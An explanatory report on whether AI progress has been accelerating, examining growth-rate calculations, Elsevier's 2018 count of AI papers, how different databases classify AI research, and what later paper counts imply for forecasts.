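# Has AI progress been accelerating? Growth in AI research output and what it implies for forecasts

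## What could be accelerating, and how growth is measured

To judge whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has been accelerating, people have counted research papers, scored AI systems on tests, estimated how much research each advance takes, and asked researchers. In 2018, the publisher Elsevier reported that the number of AI papers had grown by 12.9 percent a year. This figure is often repeated, but it measures only the growth in papers, and AI itself may have progressed at a different rate.

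Whether AI progress is accelerating matters mostly for forecasts, because extending an accelerating trend puts future capabilities at an earlier date than extending a steady one. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a 2026 newsletter essay, Todd guesses that a continuation of current trends would probably bring something like artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) in three to four years, and that an acceleration could bring it in one to two.

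### Effort, output and capability

"AI progress" can refer to at least three quantities. Research effort is the time researchers spend working and the computing power they use for experiments. Research output is the countable results of that work, mostly papers. Capability is what AI systems can do.

Suppose a hospital department runs ten drug trials a year and writes one paper on each. Its university then starts to promote people by their number of papers, so the department splits the results of each trial into two papers. Its output of papers doubles and its effort rises a little, because the extra papers take some writing, but it finds the same number of working drugs as before.

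AI capability can also rise without a matching rise in published papers. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the research done inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could speed up other developers. A finding withheld for that reason can improve the company's systems without being included in any count of papers.

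Measures of effort and capability can differ just as widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports some of METR's main numbers. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the company's own capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The comparison is rough, because the 12 comes from informal polls and interviews about the newest model while the 1.9 averages over a year. Still, nobody could have calculated one number from the other.

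Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day into its software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Counting code has the same weakness as counting papers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that eight times the code is not eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, AI coding tools alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with him.

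Extra effort may not accelerate progress at all. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), automating parts of AI research with AI systems may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace. This could happen if the easier discoveries have already been made, so that the same amount of progress takes more effort each year.

### Growth rates and doubling times

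The usual way to compare such quantities over time is the annual growth rate, the constant yearly percentage that would carry a quantity from its first value to its last:

annual growth rate g = (last value ÷ first value)^(1/years) − 1

CORE Econ's *Uneven development on a global scale*, a unit of an economics textbook, calculates the compound annual growth rate of income per head in China, which rose from $1,057 in 1960 to $9,658 in 2010. The later figure is 9.14 times the earlier one, and the fiftieth root of 9.14 is 1.0452, so income grew by an average of 4.52 percent a year. Dividing the total rise of 814 percent by fifty would give 16.28 percent, almost four times the actual rate, because each year's growth builds on the growth of the years before.

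"Years" in the formula means the number of steps between counts, so five yearly counts give four years. If a field goes from 10,000 papers in the first count to 16,305 in the fifth, taking the fourth root of the ratio gives growth of 13 percent a year. Taking the fifth root by mistake gives 10.3 percent.

The doubling time T is the number of years after which (1 + g)^T equals 2. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

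doubling time T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

A quantity growing at a constant annual rate r doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + r) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 13 percent a year, it doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.122, or 5.7 years, and multiplies by 3.4 over a decade. At 5 percent, it doubles in 14.2 years and multiplies by 1.6 over a decade. At 40 percent, it doubles in 2.1 years and multiplies by 29 over a decade.

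Many people use a shortcut, 70 divided by the percentage. It works well at 2 or 3 percent and gets worse as rates rise, as CORE Econ warn. (With yearly compounding the shortcut then gives too short a time, 1.75 years at 40 percent, although the textbook has the error running the other way.)

The same formula converts a doubling time into a growth rate. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, given as the time a skilled person would need. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 estimate that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. A paper count that grows by 13 percent a year takes 5.7 years to double, so measures of output and capability in the same field can have doubling times that differ about tenfold.

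### What people mean by "accelerating"

"Accelerating" can mean that a quantity gains more each year than it did the year before, or that its growth rate is rising. On an index, where scores usually rise in a roughly straight line, it means that the line has become steeper.

Steady growth fits the first description but not the second. The table shows this for an imaginary field that grows by exactly 13 percent a year.

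| Year | Papers | Added since the year before | Growth rate | Logarithm of papers (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | – | – | 4.000 |
| 1 | 11,300 | 1,300 | 13% | 4.053 |
| 2 | 12,769 | 1,469 | 13% | 4.106 |
| 3 | 14,429 | 1,660 | 13% | 4.159 |
| 4 | 16,305 | 1,876 | 13% | 4.212 |
| 5 | 18,424 | 2,119 | 13% | 4.265 |

A field that grows at a constant rate adds a record number of papers every year. A savings account at fixed interest grows the same way, and few people would describe it as accelerating. If the field instead added 1,300 papers every year, its growth rate would fall from 13 percent in the first year to 8.6 percent in the fifth.

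A forecast that extends 13 percent growth already includes increasingly large additions, so only a rising growth rate would change it. Elsevier's 12.9 percent growth rate can therefore show acceleration only when compared with a lower rate from earlier years.

Growth on an index should be measured in points per year, because percentages aren't meaningful on a scale with an arbitrary zero. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, includes an index of mathematical ability on which the institute set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the later GPT-5 at 150, a rise of 15 percent. Had it chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same two models would be 67 percent apart, but the gap would still be 20 points. Acceleration on an index is therefore an increase in the number of points gained per year.

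### The logarithmic scale

On a chart with a linear scale, 13 percent annual growth curves upward. So does 5 percent growth over enough years, and so does growth whose rate is slowly falling. All three look like acceleration, even though the growth rate isn't rising in any of them.

A logarithmic scale turns the curve of steady growth into a straight line, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Multiplying a number by 1.13 always adds 0.053 to its base-10 logarithm, whether the number is ten thousand or ten million, so the last column of the table climbs in equal steps. Faster steady growth gives a steeper straight line, and a rising growth rate bends the line upward. In CORE Econ's charts of income per head since 1960, South Korea's line climbs steeply all the way on the ordinary scale, but the logarithmic scale makes it easier to see that growth there slowed after 2000.

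Claims that AI is improving "exponentially" likewise describe growth at a constant percentage rate. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) re-examines METR's 2025 study, in which a straight line closely fitted the logarithm of the time horizon against the release dates of leading models. METR concluded that growth was exponential, and found that this fitted much better than either a constant yearly gain or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The paper proposes a rival hypothesis. But even if METR is right, growth was very fast without accelerating, because an acceleration would have bent the line upward.

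Changes in growth rate are easy to miss on a chart, so it helps to compute the rates as well. Todd plots the revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, on a logarithmic chart, and the line looks more or less straight. Yet revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in the first months of 2026 it was growing at a pace that would multiply it eightfold over a full year. That makes the line's slope almost 80 percent steeper in 2026 than in 2024.

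Todd attributes the bend to the companies' different growth rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards tenfold, and it would have done so even if each company had grown at a steady rate. The same can happen in any total whose parts grow at different rates, so a paper count that combines several countries or subfields can bend upward without any of them speeding up.

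### Where the window starts and ends

A growth rate computed from only the first and last values of a series ignores the years in between, as the World Bank's *Methodologies* notes of the endpoint formulas that the bank uses for some of its statistics. An unusual first or last year can therefore make growth appear to accelerate when it has not.

In a hypothetical database, the number of papers per year grows by 10 percent annually over nine years, except that the year 5 count omits a large conference and is 1,250 instead of the true 1,464. The yearly counts are 1,000, 1,100, 1,210, 1,331, 1,250, 1,611, 1,772, 1,949 and 2,144. To find out whether growth has sped up, an analyst splits the series in two and compares the halves.

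| Year of the cut | Growth rate before | Growth rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| 6 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Splitting the data at year 5, the natural midpoint, makes growth appear to more than double, because the undercount in that year lowers both the end of the earlier period and the start of the later one. If the database had instead overcounted year 5, at 1,700 papers, the same split would show growth slowing from 14.2 to 6.0 percent, enough to hide a modest real acceleration.

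When a series is long enough, the World Bank prefers to fit a straight line to the logarithms of all the yearly values and calculate the growth rate from its slope. This only partly solves the problem. If the invented series is cut at year 5, the method gives 6.6 percent for the first half and 13.5 percent for the second, because the bad year is still at the edge of both.

Long windows can hide an acceleration too. If a field grows by 5 percent a year for four years and then by 13 percent a year for four, its average annual growth rate over the eight years is 8.9 percent, which doesn't show that growth sped up. China's 4.52 percent has the same problem. At that constant rate, income would have doubled about every 16 years, but according to CORE Econ, the first doubling took 22 years and the next about 13.

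With AI models, the choice of break can matter even more, because the data are few and recent. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, compares how fast scores on a capability index rose before and after a break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the slope rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28. With the break one model earlier, at Claude Opus 4.5, it rises from 15.5 to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. The two models were released less than three months apart, and Mythos followed about two months after the second, so the larger ratio is based on a very short period. Both ratios are above 1, which is some evidence that growth in scores did speed up, but a forecaster who used the 4.28 ratio would be extrapolating from little more than one model. Epoch AI guards against this kind of problem by dropping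 single observations and checking whether a different curve then predicts best.

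## Where the 13 percent figure comes from

The 12.9 percent figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that Elsevier published in November 2018. Elsevier owns Scopus, a database of about 70 million research publications, and the report counts the AI papers in Scopus for each year from 1998 to 2017. The count grew by less than 5 percent a year in 2008–2012 and by 12.9 percent a year in 2013–2017. To count AI papers, Elsevier first had to decide which papers were about AI.

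### How Elsevier picked out the AI papers

Experts don't agree on a definition of AI. In the talk *Artificial Intelligence*, De Kleijn-Lloyd (2019) quoted one expert who called it "just statistics on steroids" and another who thought many people say AI when they mean machine learning. De Kleijn-Lloyd, then a senior vice president at Elsevier, added that what people called AI twenty years ago they may now call computer science. Elsevier therefore built its definition from the words people use when they write about AI. It took these words from research, teaching, patents and news so that the definition would suit policymakers and teachers as well as researchers.

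Elsevier first extracted about 800,000 candidate terms from textbooks, course syllabuses, patents and AI news, then cut the list in several rounds to 797. This account comes from *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020), by Georgetown University researchers who rebuilt the method after long discussions with the Elsevier team. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), a yearly survey of AI from Stanford University that used Elsevier's data, gives a starting figure of 20,000 terms, which was probably an intermediate stage.

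Elsevier then asked outside experts to comment on the list, but they couldn't agree on terms that covered the whole field and were specific to it. So Elsevier's own experts scored each term on a three-point scale, and the outside experts labelled papers instead.

Searching Scopus for the terms also returned papers unrelated to AI. "Neural networks", for example, is also a term in biology, and "ethical values" can appear in almost any field. To remove the false matches, Elsevier trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into groups, on 1,500 papers that people had selected by hand. Its inputs were how many of the 797 terms appeared in a paper's title and abstract, and how highly the experts had scored those terms.

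This left more than 600,000 publications, which Elsevier retrieved from Scopus in May 2018 (Jayabalasingham et al., 2019, *A brief historical overview of artificial intelligence research*). They include journal articles, conference papers, literature reviews and short communications.

Finally, Elsevier sorted the field into topics with the Louvain method, an algorithm that groups keywords by how often they occur in the same documents. It found seven clusters:

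- machine learning and probabilistic reasoning
- neural networks
- computer vision
- search and optimisation
- natural language processing and knowledge representation
- fuzzy systems
- planning and decision making

A paper can belong to more than one of them.

Dunham and colleagues tested their version of the method on arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints (papers that may not have gone through peer review) and choose subject labels for them. They counted a paper as AI if it had at least one of six labels, such as machine learning or robotics. By that standard, 74 percent of the papers the method selected were about AI, and it found 49 percent of the AI papers on the server. For every 100 AI papers there, it would select about 66 papers, including 49 about AI and 17 about other subjects. Elsevier's original method may have done better or worse, because Dunham and colleagues trained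 their version on arXiv and may not have matched every detail of the original.

Such errors matter more for the total than for the growth rate. If a method returns 66 papers for every 100 published each year, its total is about a third too low but its growth rate is right. Estimates of the total vary a lot. Shoham and colleagues note that Elsevier's counts were about twice those in the previous year's AI Index, which had searched Scopus differently, and about half those in a Chinese report that used another database.

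### Which kinds of AI research grew

Elsevier counted just over 60,000 AI papers for 2017. With annual growth of 12.9 percent, the 2013 count would have been about 37,000. Output grew by 5.3 percent a year over the full twenty years, according to de Kleijn-Lloyd.

Elsevier wrote in its press release, *First-of-its-kind analysis charts Artificial Intelligence research trends across the world*, that machine learning, neural networks and computer vision had both the most papers and the most growth. Shoham and colleagues put machine learning and probabilistic reasoning at 28 percent of AI papers in 2010 and 56 percent in 2017. At Elsevier's growth rates, the total number of AI papers roughly doubled over those seven years, so the number in this cluster must have roughly quadrupled. Other AI papers grew by only about a fifth, or less than 3 percent a year.

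So the 12.9 percent mostly reflects rapid growth in machine learning. Someone working on fuzzy systems or planning in 2017 might not have noticed that AI research was growing quickly.

### The comparison with all research

In the press release, Elsevier compared AI's growth with that of research in all subjects, which it put at 0.8 percent a year for 2013–2017. Jayabalasingham and colleagues, also writing for Elsevier, give the same 12.9 percent for AI but 2.3 percent for all research over the same five years. AI papers grew about 16 times as fast as papers in general by the first figure, and less than 6 times as fast by the second.

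Neither publication explains the difference. One possible reason is that Scopus keeps adding papers from past years, so a 2018 count of papers from 2017 would be lower than a 2019 count. An extra 6 percent of papers for 2017 would raise the growth rate from 0.8 to 2.3 percent. But if Elsevier recounted all research, it did not recount AI, because the AI figure still came from the May 2018 search. Adding 6 percent to the 2017 count of AI papers as well would raise their growth to 14.6 percent a year. Another possible reason is that Elsevier counted different types of publication the second time.

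Both figures are low by historical standards. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), in *Growth rates of modern science*, estimated that the number of scientific publications has grown by about 4 percent a year over the long run. AI's growth rate in 2013–2017 was about three times that, which is still fast but far less than 16 times.

It also makes AI's earlier growth look ordinary. De Kleijn-Lloyd described the 5.3 percent a year since 1998 as a lot faster than research generally, but that rate multiplies output by 2.7 between 1998 and 2017, compared with 2.1 at 4 percent. In 2008–2012, when AI papers grew by less than 5 percent a year, the field may not have grown much faster than science as a whole usually does.

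### Did growth really speed up?

Elsevier's claim that AI research accelerated is based on only two growth rates, so an unusual count near the start or end of either five-year period could have created or exaggerated the apparent acceleration.

Shoham and colleagues point out that the number of Chinese AI papers rose sharply around 2008, early in the first window, and then dropped. They suspect the rise came from government programmes, including a national science plan for 2006–2020, that offered money and other incentives for AI research. Elsevier's 2019 digest of *Artificial intelligence*, prepared for a US government commission on AI and national security, acknowledges that a "glut of conferences" somewhat inflated China's figure for 2008–2012. China published 26 percent of the world's AI papers in that period and 24 percent in the next. A high count at the start of the first window would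 make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

The last year of the second window probably has the opposite problem, because Elsevier searched Scopus in May 2018, when some papers from 2017 may not have been in the database yet. Any missing papers would have made recent growth look slower than it was.

The keywords could also have distorted the result. Researchers' vocabulary changes, so a recent list of keywords can miss more of the older papers, which would overstate growth. Dunham and colleagues drew up a separate list of 100 search terms in early 2019, and it worked best on papers from 2019 and steadily worse on older ones. Elsevier's list could have the same problem. When Dunham and colleagues rebuilt Elsevier's method, it also did worse on older papers, but they attribute this largely to their training data, which contained far more recent papers than old ones.

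Some of Elsevier's keywords, such as "back-propagation algorithm" and "cohen-grossberg neural networks", name techniques that were decades old by 2018. The OECD, which uses Elsevier's data for its own charts of AI research, lists these and a few others in *Elsevier (Scopus) data*. A list with many such terms should be reasonably good at finding older papers.

The table shows how much each problem could matter. Elsevier gave the earlier growth rate only as less than 5 percent, so the table uses an assumed rate of 4.5 percent. The error sizes are invented.

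| Assumption | Growth per year, 2008–2012 | Growth per year, 2013–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Elsevier's counts are right | 4.5% | 12.9% |
| Extra conferences raised the 2008 count by 10 percent | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| Scopus still lacked 5 percent of the AI papers from 2017 | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| The share of AI papers that the search found rose by 2.5 percent a year from 2008 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| The share rose by 2.5 percent a year, but only from 2013 | 4.5% | 10.1% |

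If the keyword search got steadily better at finding newer papers, both growth rates are too high, but the gap between them stays about the same. The search could create a false acceleration only if it improved faster in the second window than in the first. This could have happened if, for example, researchers started using the keywords more quickly after 2013.

Combining the second and last rows gives growth of 7.0 percent and then 10.1 percent, a much smaller acceleration than Elsevier reported. But only a very large error would remove the acceleration entirely. For growth in 2008–2012 to have been 12.9 percent, the 2008 count would have to be 36 percent too high. That would mean more than a quarter of the papers in it should not have been counted, which is about China's share of papers over the whole period.

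The years before 2008 also suggest that growth sped up. If output grew by 5.3 percent a year from 1998 to 2017 and by 12.9 percent a year from 2013 to 2017, it must have grown by only about 3.4 percent a year from 1998 to 2013. This comparison doesn't depend on the count for 2008.

Shoham and colleagues compare 2010–2014 with 2014–2017, so both periods start after the Chinese peak. Most of the clusters grew faster in the second period. Growth in papers on neural networks rose from 3 percent a year to 37 percent. The total therefore sped up partly because individual clusters did, unlike the combined revenue of AI companies, which sped up only because its fast-growing part became larger.

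Elsevier was therefore probably right that the number of AI papers began to grow faster in the 2010s, although the size of the change is uncertain. But a higher average in the second window doesn't mean that growth was still speeding up in 2017. The growth rate could have risen once, around 2013, and stayed at 13 percent from then on. Two rates can't establish a trend, so they don't justify forecasting 20 percent growth for the next five years.

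The choice of search terms can also change the growth rate more than any error in the table's first window. Shoham and colleagues searched Scopus for papers with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found eight times as many in 2017 as in 1996. That is growth of 10.4 percent a year, about double Elsevier's long-run rate from the same database over nearly the same period. Part of the difference could come from the phrase becoming more popular.

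### How "more papers" became "AI is accelerating"

Elsevier's press release announced that "AI research has accelerated". Strictly, its data showed that the publication of AI papers had sped up, but the sentence did at least give the growth rates for both five-year periods.

Some of the coverage left out the earlier 5 percent rate. Tech Trends, a technology website, gave readers a line to share on social media, which said that AI research had accelerated, growing by more than 12 percent annually in the past five years. Without the earlier rate for comparison, that figure shows only that growth was fast, not that it had accelerated.

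Caixin Global's *China is Top Producer of AI Papers, But Researchers Are ‘Isolated’* correctly reported growth of nearly 13 percent for AI and 0.8 percent for all research, but added that AI accounted for a significant portion of the growth in all research. That may be true, but the two rates can't show it, because a field's contribution also depends on its size. A field that grows from 10 papers to 20 has doubled, but it has added almost nothing to a total of millions.

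Jayabalasingham and colleagues went further than the press release. They conclude that the field has seen "accelerated growth and technological advances in recent years", but they measured growth only in the number of papers. They also attribute the high growth rate to cheaper computing and larger datasets without testing other explanations, such as the government incentives that may have produced the Chinese peak of 2008.

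The US commission received the figures in a stronger form than the other policy bodies did. Elsevier's digest for it described AI research output as "accelerating in recent years to more than 12% per annum", again without giving the earlier growth rate. The OECD was more careful and presented the data as counts of scientific publications. Shoham and colleagues put Elsevier's counts in a chapter on the volume of activity, along with course enrolments and conference attendance, and covered AI systems' capabilities in a separate chapter on technical performance.

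## What later counts of papers show

Several organisations have counted AI papers since Elsevier's 2018 report. All found growth, but their estimates range from about 8 to about 26 percent a year.

Stanford University's AI Index used Elsevier's numbers in 2018 and now does its own count. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives about 102,000 AI papers for 2013 and 258,000 for 2024.

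Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researchers rebuilt Elsevier's method, publishes its counts through its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). CSET found 1.34 million AI articles for 2017–2022, and the yearly number was 132 percent higher in 2022 than in 2017.

A more recent Elsevier count found that world output grew nearly sevenfold from 2015 to 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026). The article reports that British output rose from 2,660 papers in 2015, or 5.9 percent of the world total, to 14,279 in 2024, or 4.6 percent. That implies about 45,000 papers worldwide in 2015 and 310,000 in 2024.

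Digital Science, the company behind the Dimensions database, counted far fewer papers, just under 10,000 in 2000 and 60,000 in 2024. These figures come from *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025), a news item from UKSG, an association of librarians and publishers.

Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) report the fastest growth. For *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, they searched The Lens, an open database, for 214 AI phrases that the OECD had compiled.

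| Count | What counts as AI | Documents | Years | First and last value | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | English-language computer science papers that a topic classifier labels as AI | Journal and conference papers, preprints, books, dissertations | 2013–2024 | 102,000 to 258,000 | 8.8% (arithmetic) |
| ETO | Papers in any field, with an English title or abstract, that a trained classifier labels as AI | Journal and conference papers, working papers, preprints | 2017–2022 | About 141,000 to 327,000 (estimated) | 18.3% (arithmetic) |
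| Elsevier, in Times Higher Education | Not given | Papers in Scopus | 2015–2024 | About 45,000 to 310,000 | 24% (arithmetic) |
| Digital Science, in UKSG | Not given | Publications in Dimensions | 2000–2024 | Just under 10,000 to 60,000 | 7.8% (arithmetic) |
| Hajkowicz and colleagues | Papers in any field with one of 214 phrases in the title, abstract or keywords | Peer-reviewed articles, conference papers, books and chapters | 2017–2021 | 3.1 million in all for 1960–2021 | 26% (their average) |

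The yearly values for ETO are estimates from its total and its growth figure, and they assume that growth was even.

Some of the spread in growth rates comes from the choice of years. The Dimensions count starts in 2000 and includes the slow growth before 2013, so its rate of 7.8 percent a year is compatible with much faster recent growth. But Stanford HAI and Elsevier cover nearly the same years, and Elsevier's rate is still almost three times Stanford HAI's.

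### What happens to one paper

If a hospital team trains a neural network to find tumours in scans and publishes the result in a radiology journal, some of these counts would include the paper and others wouldn't.

The AI Index takes its papers from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research. The Index's staff classify only the papers that OpenAlex files under computer science, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). If OpenAlex files the tumour paper under medicine alone, the Index doesn't count it.

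If it also has a computer science label, it goes to the CSO Classifier, a program that sorts papers using a map of 15,000 computer science topics and the links between them. The program works on a paper's title and abstract in three steps:

1. It looks for exact topic names, so the phrase "neural networks" would produce a match.
2. It looks for topics that the text suggests without naming them. For this it uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings.
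3. It removes topics that don't fit with the rest and adds the broader subjects above those that remain. "Neural networks" could bring in "machine learning" in this way.

The tumour paper would then probably count as AI.

CSET's classifier identifies AI papers in every field. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) describe how they trained it on papers from arXiv, where authors choose subject labels and volunteer editors check them. The classifier learned which wording tends to go with AI by comparing papers that had any of six AI labels with papers that had none. It would probably classify the tumour paper as AI wherever it appeared.

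Schoeberl and colleagues tested the classifier on arXiv papers held out of its training. Of the papers it selected, 89 percent had an AI label, and it found 87 percent of the papers that had one. It found 81 percent of papers from leading AI conferences. CSET's older keyword list found only half.

One of the papers it missed was "Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference", which appeared at AAAI, a major AI conference, in 2014. The classifier may have rejected it because the title sounds like statistics. Another was a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, from a conference on the World Wide Web. Few people would call that AI research, so the 81 percent probably slightly understates how well the classifier works.

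For *AI articles, by selected country*, the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics classified papers by the subject class of their journal, and examined individual papers only in multidisciplinary journals. By that method, a paper on tumours in a radiology journal would count as medicine, however much AI it contained.

### Why the growth rates differ

The number of AI papers counted depends heavily on the method used to identify them, even within a single database. Schoeberl and colleagues applied four methods to the same 72.6 million publications: keywords, subject scores, the arXiv classifier and clusters of papers that cite each other. Each method selected between 1.7 and 2.7 million AI papers. About five million papers counted as AI by at least one method, but only 595,000 by all four.

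Missing the same share of papers every year wouldn't change a count's growth rate, so the counts must disagree more about some years than others. The AI Index and Elsevier disagree mainly about the early years. If the AI Index count grew steadily, it was about 121,000 papers in 2015, compared with Elsevier's 45,000. By 2024, Elsevier's count was larger, at 310,000 compared with 258,000.

One possible explanation for this pattern is that the AI Index may use a broader definition of AI, which takes in more of the older topics. In 2024 it included about 20,600 papers on knowledge-based systems and 17,500 on evolutionary computation, and neither number had grown much since 2023. Including many papers on slow-growing topics lowers the overall growth rate.

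Alternatively, Elsevier's new search, like any recent list of keywords, may miss a larger share of older papers than of newer ones. Times Higher Education doesn't describe Elsevier's search method, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

The AI Index leaves out most applied AI research, such as the tumour paper, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap. Applied research has grown quickly. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the number of papers that combine AI and medicine rose by 213 percent from 2019 to 2024, or 26 percent a year. But these papers make up only about a tenth of AI research. If everything else grew by 17 percent a year, including them would raise the total rate by about one percentage point. Hajkowicz and colleagues also found that AI publishing had grown faster in computer science than in any other field.

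Preprints don't explain it either. They made up about a quarter of the AI Index's papers in 2024, and Hajkowicz and colleagues, who found the fastest growth, excluded them.

Language may matter more. CSET used to include a large Chinese database and warned in *Counting AI Research* that this could make its results differ from other counts. It has since lost much of its access. ETO's *Documentation* attributes this to Chinese policies and states that the current counts include only papers with an English title or abstract. If Chinese researchers have been switching from Chinese journals to English ones, an English-only count would record the switch as an increase in papers.

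Paper counts also depend on how AI is defined. Draux, in *Research on artificial intelligence*, used the same Dimensions database as Digital Science's other count but defined AI as six research fields, including bioinformatics and theoretical chemistry. By that definition, China alone published nearly 60,000 AI papers in 2023, while the narrower count found 60,000 worldwide in 2024.

### One index, several histories

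The AI Index has changed its data source or method several times, and each change rewrote the past as well as the latest year.

| Edition | First value | Last value | Growth per year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 162,444 (2010) | 334,497 (2021) | 6.8% |
| 2023 | 200,000 (2010) | Almost 500,000 (2021) | 8.7% |
| 2024 | 88,000 (2010) | 242,290 (2022) | 8.8% |
| 2025 | 102,000 (2013) | 242,740 (2023) | 9.1% |
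| 2026 | 102,000 (2013) | 257,890 (2024) | 8.8% |

The figures for 2022 come from Popular Science, and those for 2023 from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023). The next edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), also used CSET's data. But CSET had changed its sources and methods, and the reported total for 2021 fell from almost 500,000 to about 240,000. In 2025, Stanford HAI switched to OpenAlex and the CSO Classifier.

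Combining counts from different editions can give misleading growth rates. The 2024 edition lists 242,290 papers for 2022 and the 2025 edition lists 242,740 for 2023, which would imply growth of 0.2 percent. Using the 2025 edition for both years gives growth of 19.7 percent.

The long-run growth rates vary much less than the totals. They range from 6.8 to 9.1 percent a year, whereas totals for the same year differ by a factor of two. The 2020 AI Index, an older edition that used Scopus, is an exception. According to Hajkowicz and colleagues, it found an almost twelvefold rise over twenty years, or about 13 percent a year. Elsevier's 2018 report used the same database for a similar period and found 5.3 percent.

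Other series have changed just as quietly. Our World in Data's popular chart *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2025) covered papers in English and Chinese and included books and theses. The 2026 version, published six months later, required an English title or abstract and no longer listed books or theses. The chart's world total is the sum of country totals, so a paper with authors in the United States and Japan counts twice. If international collaboration becomes more common, this total will grow faster than the number of papers.

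### The 12.9 percent rate as a forecast

Elsevier's 2018 report counted about 60,000 AI papers for 2017. Extending the report's growth rate of 12.9 percent a year would have given a forecast of about 140,000 for 2024.

Elsevier's newer count for 2024 is about 310,000 papers, or 2.2 times the forecast. Output would have had to grow by 26 percent a year to reach that number from 60,000.

A wider definition could account for some of the difference. But the old growth rate implies 47,000 papers in 2015, close to the newer count of 45,000, so it is less likely that the definition explains the whole difference. It still could if the newer search includes recent terms, such as "large language model", that add almost no papers in 2015 and a great many in 2024.

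Comparing the forecast with totals from other databases is nearly useless, because it is far below the AI Index's 258,000 but more than twice the 60,000 in Dimensions. A fairer test is whether each count grew by 12.9 percent a year from its own starting value, since this removes the effect of differences in size.

| Count | Years | Expected at 12.9 percent a year | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier, in Times Higher Education | 2015–2024 | 3.0-fold | 6.9-fold |
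| Hajkowicz and colleagues | 2016–2021 | 1.8-fold | About 3.2-fold |
| ETO | 2017–2022 | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Stanford HAI, 2024 edition, journals only | 2015–2022 | 2.3-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 2013–2024 | 3.8-fold | 2.5-fold |

The forecast was too low according to three of these counts, about right according to one and too high according to one. Four of the counts start before 2017, so they partly cover the years that Elsevier used to calculate the rate. But the count by Hajkowicz and colleagues overlaps with those years by only one year, and ETO's doesn't overlap at all. The forecast was too low according to both.

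Changing how a count defines AI papers can still distort these ratios, though probably less than it distorts the totals. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, based on an earlier release of its data, reported 1.2 million papers for 2017–2022 and growth of 121 percent. The later release had 1.34 million and 132 percent for the same years. Between releases, the total rose by about 12 percent, but the annual growth rate rose only from 17.2 to 18.3 percent.

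### Did growth rise after 2017, and has it slowed since?

The growth rate of AI papers in Scopus almost certainly rose. Elsevier attributes the nearly sevenfold increase to "particularly rapid expansion after 2018", and the rise from 12.9 to about 26 percent a year is too large for small errors to explain. Times Higher Education reports figures for only the first and last years, so we can't tell from its article whether growth has slowed again.

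The growth rate also rose in The Lens, though perhaps not for the reason Hajkowicz and colleagues emphasise. They compare 26 percent a year in 2017–2021 with an average of 17 percent for all earlier years back to 1960, which include decades when the field was tiny. They also point out that more than half of all AI papers appeared in the last five years, but this would be true without any acceleration, because in a field that has always grown by 17 percent a year, the latest five years hold 54 percent of all papers.

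The figures for AI's share of all research are better evidence. The share rose from about 1 percent in 1995 to 3 percent in 2017, growing roughly 5 percent a year. It then grew about 15 percent a year, reaching 5.3 percent by 2021. The series ends before ChatGPT's release.

CSET's data suggest that the rise came earlier. The AI Index's 2024 edition used these data and reported that the number of journal papers grew only modestly from 2010 to 2015, then by 13 percent a year until 2022. This fits Elsevier's original finding of faster growth from 2013, but it doesn't show growth speeding up again after 2017. ETO's figure of 18 percent a year is higher, but it is based on a different set of papers and has no matching figure for earlier years.

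The same edition found that the total grew by only 1.1 percent in 2022, but growth probably did not stop that suddenly. Journal papers rose by 4.5 percent that year and conference papers by 30 percent, and Stanford HAI advised caution because new publications reach the databases late.

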